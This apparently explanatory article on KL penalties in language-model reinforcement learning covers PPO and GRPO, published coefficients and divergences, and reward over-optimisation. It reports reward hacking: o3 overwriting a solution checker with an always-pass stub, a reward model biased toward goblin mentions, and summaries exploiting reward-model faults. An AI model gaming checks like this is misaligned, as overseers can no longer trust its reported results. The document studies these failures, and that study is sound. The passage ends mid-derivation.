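# KL penalties in language-model reinforcement learning: how much divergence was spent, why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty, and what this did to reward hacking

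## What is a KL penalty, and why was it expected to limit reward hacking?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the reward as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used such a penalty when training a version of GPT-2 on human judgments. The penalty became the usual guard against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers did not intend. From 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, weakened or dropped the penalty.

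### Policies and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy* $\pi$, which gives a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. Training samples responses from the policy, scores each one with a reward $r(x, y)$, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also keep a frozen *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model from which the run started.

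In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts human preferences. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. Their reward model gives each summary a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log-odds that a person would prefer one summary to the other.

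Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a *verifier*. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name along with an open training recipe, and used verifiers for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints. On grade-school maths problems, the verifier extracted the final number and gave 10 points if it matched the known answer and zero otherwise. For code, a verifier can run unit tests.

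Developers want useful summaries and working programs, the *true reward*, but they can compute only a stand-in, the *proxy reward*, so training increases that instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy reward" for learned reward models, rule-based checks and language models acting as judges. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the true reward, or that reduce it.

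OpenAI ran into a mild case of reward hacking. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). According to Rogero's summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cause was a reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It scored answers that mentioned such creatures above similar answers that didn't.

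A model can also tamper with the test itself. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was given programming-contest problems to solve, but it wrote a trivial program and replaced the function that checks solutions with a stub that always reports success. This happened in an evaluation, where the model received no reward for its score. METR takes it as evidence that o3 learned the habit in training, presumably on similar tasks.

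### Divergence and its price

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

averaged over prompts as well. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a slide lecture from a course on post-training, shows how short the computation is: sample responses from the policy, look up the log-probability of the same tokens under both models, add up along each response, and subtract. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A response that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference model does contributes 0.69 nats, and one that it makes ten times as likely contributes 2.3. A policy that always gave one and the same response, which the reference model would give one time in a thousand, would sit at 6.9 nats.

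The order of the two models matters. The samples come from the policy, so the penalty is large when the policy regularly writes things that the reference model would almost never write. If the policy stops writing something that the reference model often wrote, the lost response adds nothing directly, and the penalty rises only through whatever the policy writes more often instead.

The objective, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for RLHF, is to maximise

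$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much average reward a change in behaviour must add per nat of KL divergence to improve the penalized objective. For example, a change that raises the average reward by 1 and the divergence by 5 nats improves the objective only if $\beta$ is below 0.2.

The divergence a model reaches depends on much besides the coefficient $\beta$, so $\beta$ alone doesn't show how far the model moved, although people often quote it as if it did. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and used a controller that raised $\beta$ when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the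 policy had stayed too close, by at most 2 per cent per update. Divergence also depends on the starting model: in *Tulu 3*, a model trained only on example answers moved further at a given $\beta$ than one that had also had preference training. The largest $\beta$ used for reinforcement learning in that report was in a run of the 70-billion-parameter model. Its divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, and the report suggests this was probably because of a low learning rate.

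The relative strength of the penalty at a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 on the starting model's samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, each nat of divergence therefore subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a correct answer, so with the same coefficient each nat subtracts one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer.

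Length causes a separate confusion. The log of a product is a sum, so divergence accumulates along a response. Take a policy that differs from its reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a difference that would be hard to notice at any single token:

| Length of response | Divergence per token | Divergence per response |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens (a short answer) | 0.01 nats | 3 nats |
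| 10,000 tokens (a long chain of reasoning) | 0.01 nats | 100 nats |

Nats are logarithmic, so the gap in probability between 3 and 100 nats is much wider than a factor of 33. At 3 nats, the policy makes its own responses about 20 times as likely as the reference model does, on a geometric average. At 100 nats, the factor is about $10^{43}$. Conversely, a total of 3 nats spread over 10,000 tokens is 0.0003 nats per token. A *KL budget* is the total divergence that a developer allows a run or that the run ends up with. It is hard to interpret without the length of the responses, because a "KL of 0.05" could be the total for a model that has barely moved from the reference or the per-token average for one that has moved a long way.

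### Where the penalty enters: PPO and GRPO

The formula leaves open how an algorithm should apply the penalty, and the two commonest algorithms do it differently.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early RLHF work, estimates whether choosing each token turned out better or worse than expected. The expectation comes from a *value model*, which is trained to predict the reward still to come from a partly written response. The difference between the outcome and the expectation is the token's *advantage*. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the direction the advantage favours, PPO stops pushing it further. Clipping compares the policy with the recent version that wrote the samples, so it keeps each step small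 but doesn't stop many small steps from adding up to a large change. The KL penalty is meant to limit that cumulative change.

In PPO-based RLHF, the penalty is part of the reward. At each token, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is subtracted from the reward, and the reward model's score is added only at the end of the response. Each token's advantage combines the score and the penalties, so divergence later in the response can lower the advantage of an earlier token. The value model also has to predict future penalties as well as the final score.

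*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) mainly to remove the value model. That model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when a score arrives only at the last one. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper). It subtracts this average from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in the response.

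Suppose the group has eight answers to a maths problem, and two are right. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of a right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and every token of a wrong answer gets about −0.6. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal.

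GRPO as first published keeps the KL penalty but moves it out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, as a separate term beside the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* does this to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantage. It also estimates the divergence with a different formula, which later turned out to matter. The loss averages over the tokens of each response, so it uses the divergence per token. This averaging scales down the reward's effect by the same factor, so it does not by itself weaken the penalty. But dividing the rewards by their standard deviation does change the penalty's strength relative to the reward. A correct answer worth 10 points now produces the same advantages as one worth 1, so a $\beta$ from a GRPO recipe and a $\beta$ from a PPO recipe are not on the same scale, even when both papers call it the KL coefficient.

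*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative variant that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round. This *reference reset* returns the measured divergence to zero without changing the model, so the final KL from a run with resets measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset.

### Why distance from the start was supposed to help

Stiennon and colleagues describe their reward model as an imperfect representation of the labelers' preferences, because it has limited capacity and was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Its scores are informative on similar summaries, but a high score on very different text may mean nothing, and optimisation pushes the policy towards high scores in either case. Developers can't list the reward model's errors in advance, but they know roughly where its training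 data came from, and in early RLHF much of it came from the starting model or close relatives. A penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model therefore also keeps it near the kind of text on which the scores are informative.

Collecting new human labels during training would address the problem more directly. Ziegler and colleagues had people label samples from the policy as it changed, and refitted the reward model at intervals. This helped with summarisation, but it made the software fragile and the quality of the labels hard to control. A large part of the KL penalty's appeal is that it needs only the reference model's probabilities for tokens the policy has already generated.

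The KL penalty's second purpose is to keep text fluent and varied. If only reward counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the reward-only objective itself. Ziegler and colleagues showed what this looks like by training a policy, without the penalty, to write continuations of fiction passages that score well on a sentiment classifier. Given a sentence about a woman and the man she loved, it produced "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" in two separate samples. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness only produced different gibberish. In their main style experiments, people judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and the researchers deliberately relied on the penalty to keep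 the text coherent and relevant.

An accident in the same project showed that the KL penalty could keep a policy's writing fluent without making its content acceptable. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so under the reversed reward the policy learned to write only those, fluently and whatever the prompt.

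The argument that a KL penalty limits reward hacking therefore also assumes that the reference model would rarely write the hacks. Gibberish fits that assumption, but milder faults may not. For example, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues had a bias towards length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time. A policy can exploit that bias with ordinary sentences.

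The argument about training data is much weaker when the reward comes from a verifier. A program that checks whether the final answer is 42 has no training data, and it is as accurate on strange text as on familiar text. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to this kind of over-optimisation and gives that as the reason the penalty now plays a smaller role. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. But a verifier can also be exploited, as o3's stub shows, and code that overwrites a test need not look strange. *Tulu 3* kept the penalty when it replaced the reward model with a program, but many of the reasoning recipes that followed dropped it.

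## How strong were the penalties in RLHF, and how far did the models move?

Nearly all the published numbers on KL penalties in RLHF come from papers written between 2019 and 2024, mostly before reasoning recipes began to weaken or drop the penalty. The coefficients in these papers differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because the papers scale the reward and count divergence differently. Some developers may also have restrained their models far more than others, but we can't check this for several of the best-known models because their final divergence hasn't been published.

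### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues used their controller for the continuation tasks, with a target of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. Each update of β has four steps:

1. Measure the divergence of the current policy from the reference model.
2. Subtract the target and divide by the target, which gives the relative error.
3. Clip the error so that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
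4. Multiply β by one plus a tenth of the clipped error.

In symbols, with $D$ for the measured divergence, $D^{*}$ for the target and $e$ for the clipped error,

$$e = \min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{D}{D^{*}} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \frac{e}{10}\right)\beta_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.05 and the policy has reached 13 nats. The relative error is 0.3, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent to 0.051. At 10.5 nats the error would be 0.05, which is within the clipping limits, and β would rise by half a per cent. At 4 nats the error would be −0.6, clipped to −0.2, and β would fall to 0.049.

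The clip stops one noisy measurement from moving β very far. It also slows the controller, since β needs about 35 updates at the maximum rate to double. The continuation tasks used 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, so if β changes once per batch, those 35 updates take only about 2 per cent of training.

With a controller, the experimenter chooses a target divergence and the controller adjusts β during training to reach it. The scale of the reward then matters much less. Doubling every reward would at first move the policy further from the reference model, but β would rise until the divergence returned to the target. The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which moves the policy further from the reference model whether or not the extra divergence does any good.

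Most developers have since gone back to a constant coefficient. Lambert traces the adaptive controller to a variant in the original PPO paper, which doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the KL near a target. He describes modern practice as a small fixed β or, in many reasoning recipes, no KL term at all. TRL, a widely used library for this kind of training, still had an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. The current version of open-instruct, the code behind *Tulu 3*, defaults to a fixed β of 0.05, applied in the loss. Users can override this default, and Lambert shows a run from the same codebase with β set to zero.

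Small research projects still use targets. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) trains with PPO in TRL, with an initial coefficient of 0.5 and a target of 3 nats, on responses of up to 200 tokens. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which fine-tunes Llama 3.2 models with GRPO, adjusts β in larger steps. It leaves β alone while the divergence is within 20 per cent of the target, and otherwise multiplies or divides it by 1.5, within limits of 0.02 and 0.15. A β of 0.05 would rise to 0.075 in one step, whereas the 2019 controller would have raised it to 0.051. The target is 0.03, which is probably a per-token figure because GRPO normally averages the divergence over tokens. On that basis, 6 nats over a 24-token continuation is 0.25 per token, about 8 times the target rather than 200 times.

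### Fixed coefficients from 2020 to 2024

Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.05 for both main runs. Later work at OpenAI lowered it. Most runs in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02. The researchers generally picked the coefficient ad hoc to keep divergence in a range they considered reasonable, doing by hand roughly what the controller had done automatically. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues also used 0.02 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for the GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters that became InstructGPT. They tested other values and found that human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

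Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a coefficient of only 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They thought that such a small penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and might be entirely unnecessary. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) described the penalty as useful for stabilising training and reducing reward hacking. It used coefficients of 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion.

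*Tulu 3* comes last in this series because it kept the RLHF objective and replaced only the reward. Its 8-billion-parameter model used a β of 0.05. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it gives 0.07 in the caption to a table of settings and 0.7 in the text. The caption also gives 0.07 for the warm-up ratio, where the text gives 0.1, so the mistake is more likely in the caption.

| Run | Year | β or target | Scale of the reward | Final divergence | Counted over |
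|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | 2019 | target of 10 nats | variance of 1 | 10 nats (the target) | a response of 24 tokens |
| Same, vivid continuations | 2019 | target of 6 nats | variance of 1 | 6 nats (the target) | a response of 24 tokens |
| Same, news summaries | 2019 | 0.1 | variance of 1 | not reported | – |
| Same, Reddit summaries | 2019 | 0.03 | variance of 1 | not reported | – |
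| Stiennon and colleagues, early 1.3B run | 2020 | 0.35 | log-odds | 1.8 nats | a response of up to 48 tokens |
| Same, later 1.3B run | 2020 | 0.10 | log-odds | 3.8 nats | same |
| Same, later 1.3B run | 2020 | 0.07 | log-odds | 9.4 nats | same |
| Same, later 1.3B run | 2020 | 0.05 | log-odds | 19.0 nats | same |
| Same, final 1.3B model | 2020 | 0.05 | log-odds | 18.0 nats | same |
| Same, final 6.7B model | 2020 | 0.05 | log-odds | 14.0 nats | same |
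| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 2022 | 0.02 | log-odds | not reported | – |
| Bai and colleagues, up to 52B | 2022 | 0.001 | log-odds | typically under 100 nats | a response (implied) |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | 2023 | 0.01 | whitened | not reported | – |
| Same, 34B and 70B | 2023 | 0.005 | whitened | not reported | – |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | 2024 | 0.05 | 10 per correct answer | plotted, no figure in the text | – |
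| Same, 70B | 2024 | 0.7 (0.07 in a caption) | 10 per correct answer | well below 1 | a response (implied) |

The three later runs of Stiennon and colleagues are the most informative rows because they share a reward model and a starting model. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the final divergence by five, which is close to what a rough calculation predicts. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. If the reward is $a\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, then the penalized reward $a\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is largest when the divergence equals $(a/2\beta)^2$, so halving β should multiply the divergence by four. Three runs can't confirm the rule, but both the data and the calculation suggest that a small change in β can greatly change how far a model moves.

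We can also calculate the total penalty for two of the papers that score responses in log-odds. For the final 1.3B model of Stiennon and colleagues, 18 nats at 0.05 each come to 0.9 units of reward. When one summary scores 0.9 higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 71 per cent of the time. For Bai and colleagues, 100 nats at 0.001 each come to 0.1 units, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5 per cent. Their policies could therefore move more than five times as far for a ninth of the penalty, which helps explain why Bai and colleagues doubted that the penalty did anything.

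### Why the coefficients cannot be compared

That comparison was possible only because the two papers define reward in nearly the same way. Usually they don't, and the scale of the reward matters as much as β. If every reward doubles, the objective becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

Doubling the rewards has the same effect on which policy is best as halving β, because multiplying the whole objective by 2 doesn't change which policy maximizes it. For example, at β = 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds 1 to the average reward and 15 nats to the divergence incurs a penalty of 1.5, so it lowers the objective by 0.5. If the rewards double, the gain becomes 2 and the same change raises the objective by 0.5. Halving β to 0.05 instead reduces the penalty to 0.75, so the change raises the objective by 0.25.

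Rescaling the reward changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy, though papers often don't mention this. *Llama 2* is an exception. It whitens the reward, shifting and rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, partly to balance it against the KL term. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, whitening would halve them, and a β of 0.01 would restrain the policy as much as 0.02 would have on the raw scores. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues only shifted their scores so that human-written summaries or answers averaged zero, which doesn't change the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues used the raw score, and say there is "no good reason" to do so except that earlier work had.

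*Tulu 3* also normalises, but it rescales the advantages after subtracting the penalty from the reward. This scales the reward and penalty together, so the balance between them stays the same.

Even on the shared log-odds scale, coefficients are only roughly comparable. A reward model that separates good responses sharply from bad ones produces a wider spread of scores than an unsure one, so the same β restrains the policy less. The best coefficient also depends on how accurate the reward model stays under optimisation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared two reward models and found that overall performance dropped a lot as β shrank with the 13-billion-parameter model, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model tolerated smaller values and did better at them. Researchers still reuse published coefficients. *REBEL* (2024) uses a KL coefficient of 0.05 for Reddit summaries, both for PPO and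 for several rival algorithms, the same value Stiennon and colleagues used for that task four years earlier.

The total penalty grows with response length because it is summed over tokens, while the reward is given once per response. Suppose a policy differs from its reference model by 0.3 nats per token, and β is 0.05. A 40-token summary then has a divergence of 12 nats and a penalty of 0.6, while a 400-token reply has a divergence of 120 nats and a penalty of 6. If rewards are on a log-odds scale, offsetting a penalty of 6 requires a reward gain equivalent to people preferring the new reply by about 400 to 1. This may partly explain why coefficients fell when developers moved from short summaries to chat assistants.

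*Tulu 3* lists a "KL penalty coefficient" of 5 for preference training and 0.05 for reinforcement learning on its 8B model, but the two values are not directly comparable. The preference stage uses a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. This form averages the log-ratio between policy and reference model over the length of the response, so on a 100-token response, a coefficient of 5 on the average is the same as 0.05 on the total.

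Papers also estimate the divergence in different ways. The standard estimate for a sampled response is the log-ratio itself. *DMoERM* (2024) replaces it with half the square of the log-ratio. When the two models are close, the averages of the two estimates are nearly equal, but for individual responses, and for models that have moved apart, they can differ widely:

| Log-ratio of a response | Standard estimate | Half the square |
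|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |

The standard estimate slightly rewards a response that has become less likely than it was under the reference model, while the squared version penalises it. The same β therefore penalises the two policies differently, and KL values from the two papers can't be compared directly.

The papers also measured divergence from different reference models. Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained language model, further trained on fiction for the continuation tasks, and lowered its sampling temperature, which concentrates its probability on the more likely words. Stiennon and colleagues used a model that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts. *Tulu 3* used a model that had already been through training on example answers and preference training, so its final divergence covers only the last and smallest part of the distance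 from the pretrained model.

InstructGPT's training restrained the policy in a second way, which β doesn't measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some public benchmarks, such as the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. To counter this, they added updates that trained the policy to predict its original pretraining text, with a coefficient of 27.8 and eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes. Like a KL penalty, these updates pull the policy towards ordinary text, but they use documents that the policy didn't write. When the researchers left out these updates and raised β from its usual 0.02 to 2.0, the benchmark losses remained and the reward dropped significantly.

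The coefficient determines the final divergence only if training runs until reward and penalty balance, and many runs probably stop well before that. Under the formula Ziegler and colleagues give, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a whitened reward and the β of 0.01 from *Llama 2*, this would raise a response's probability relative to one scoring a standard deviation lower by a factor of $e^{100}$. Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, which presumably left the policy far from that optimum. In such a run, the stopping point and the learning rate may affect the divergence more than β does. Consistent with this, *Tulu 3* reports that in early experiments with a higher learning rate than the final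 70B run had, the divergence sometimes exploded and average scores fell.

### How far the models moved

The final divergences that developers have reported range from below 1 nat, for the 70B model in *Tulu 3*, to somewhere under 100 nats, for the assistants of Bai and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues measured values from 1.8 to 19 nats.

Most of these policies diverged from their reference models by more similar amounts per token than the totals suggest. Ziegler and colleagues' targets come to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries tended towards the upper end of their 48-token limit, which puts the two final models at roughly 0.3 and 0.4. If a reply from Bai and colleagues' assistant were 300 tokens long, 100 nats would be 0.33 per token, so the policy with the largest total in the table could have changed no more per token than the early summarisation models.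 At 0.4 nats per token, a policy makes each token it writes about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model does, on a geometric average. The 70B model of *Tulu 3* is the outlier, with a divergence below 1 nat, which over a 200-token solution would be less than 0.005 nats per token.

These totals can also be compared with the divergence from picking the best of several samples. Stiennon and colleagues also tried drawing $N$ summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward, which has a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With 8 samples this is 1.2 nats, and with 512 it is 5.2. By the same formula, 1.8 nats corresponds to the best of about 15 samples, 14 nats to the best of about 3 million, and 18 nats to the best of about 180 million. The trained model's summaries were not necessarily as good as the best of 180 million, since reinforcement learning can also use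 up divergence on changes that earn no reward. But a fixed β of 0.05 let the policy move much further than anyone could have gone by sampling and choosing, even though 0.05 sounds like a firm penalty.

These divergence figures rest on very few measurements. Of the six papers in the table, only Stiennon and colleagues list coefficients beside the resulting divergences. Ziegler and colleagues give target divergences for two tasks but no divergence figures for their summarisers. Bai and colleagues give a typical upper bound, and *Tulu 3* describes one model's divergence in words and plots the other's. The papers on InstructGPT and the Llama 2 chat models, which OpenAI and Meta released for public use, give coefficients but no final divergences.

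## Did quality fall as RLHF models moved further from their starting point?

In nearly every experiment that tracked both quality and divergence, quality rose at first and then fell as divergence increased. The turning point varied widely with the reward model, the training method and sometimes the size of the policy, so developers can't copy a safe KL budget from any of these experiments.

### Summaries that got worse

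Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL coefficients, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Policies that moved a moderate distance from the supervised model improved on it. As policies moved further away, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

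OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post on the same project, shows the effect on summaries of one Reddit post, in which a 28-year-old man in San Jose wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The first of three summaries reads "Is it too late for me to be a gymnaste?!" The second, from a more strongly optimised policy, is tidier and mentions San Jose. The third begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the rest is worse. Stiennon and colleagues print the same text among their samples from a policy with a KL of about 250 nats. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so this is more than 5 nats per token. On a geometric average, the policy made each token it wrote about 180 times as likely as the reference model did. Their final models had KLs of 14 and 18 nats.

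The policy wrote nearly the same sentence for posts about a landlord's broken fridge, a roommate's rent and an employee who watched Netflix all day. It usually put "stubbornly" near the start and a misspelt plea for help at the end, though the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. The plea may have exploited a fault in the reward model. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts whose writers weren't asking for advice, their smaller reward model scored the worsened version higher about two-thirds of the time. They ran that test on a later reward model than the one used to train this policy, so the connection is a guess.

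Scores that aren't learned can fail in the same way. The same researchers optimised summaries for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, by drawing many samples and keeping the one that scored highest. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Why reward follows the square root of divergence

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper check. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policies higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust. The check probably understates the problem, because two models trained on similar data can make the same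 mistakes.

Bai and colleagues explain why the reward in these runs rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ by considering a small shift $\delta$ in the policy during training.

1. The starting policy was not trained for this reward, so it has no reason to sit at a maximum. The reward therefore changes in proportion to $\delta$.
2. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so the start is a minimum. Near a minimum, a smooth quantity grows in proportion to $\delta^2$.
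3. Reward is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

If the first 4 nats raise the reward by 1 point, a total of 16 nats raises it by 2 points and 36 nats by 3. The researchers conclude that most of RLHF training stays in the region where the small-change approximation holds. They also conjecture that the line might be an upper bound on the reward available at a given divergence, and that a policy still on the line may only be concentrating on things it could already do. But this is the proxy reward, which can keep climbing along the line after quality has stopped improving.

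In an earlier stage of the same project, over-optimised policies still wrote fluently, but many gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. When the researchers separated the prompts, one policy's harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the training data, while its helpfulness scores were in the normal range. They judged it over-optimised on harmlessness and probably under-optimised on helpfulness, a difference that a single KL figure for the policy would not have shown.

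### The gold and proxy experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall in much finer detail by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The study treated this model's scores as the truth by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels and optimised policies against them. They could then score any policy with both its proxy and the gold model at almost no cost.

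They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs with no KL penalty at all. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The formula for its divergence, which Stiennon and colleagues also used, has a short derivation. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let $F$ be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below a given one. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log F$ over the winning responses is $-1/n$. So

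$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 64$ this is about 3.2 nats. Even $n = 60{,}000$ gives only 10.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score, measured from zero at the starting policy:

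$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation eats into the gain. To find the peak for RL, set the slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d = \frac{a}{b} - 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \exp\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right).$$

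The same algebra gives the other landmarks:

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $\exp(a/b - 1)$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\exp(a/b - 1)$ |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak KL |

With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ for RL, the gold score peaks at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8, and returns to zero at about 148 nats. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain grows to 3.1. Because the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, a modest improvement in the reward model can allow a much larger divergence. The experiments showed a similar pattern, with $a$ for RL barely changing as the proxy grew while $b$ fell smoothly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly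 better than chance.

The best-of-n curve is better supported than the RL curve. The researchers chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats. They chose the RL curve because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right very close to the start because its slope there is infinite.

An inaccurate reward model does not by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score would then bring, on average, a true gain of

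$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score would be real, so optimisation would be wasteful but never harmful. Errors with heavier tails can behave very differently. The researchers attribute the observed fall in quality mainly to the policy moving outside the range of text on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where people stop wanting it.

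On that account, new labels on the policy's current output should help, and the RL formula gives a rough idea of how much. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model at each, the total becomes

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k),$$

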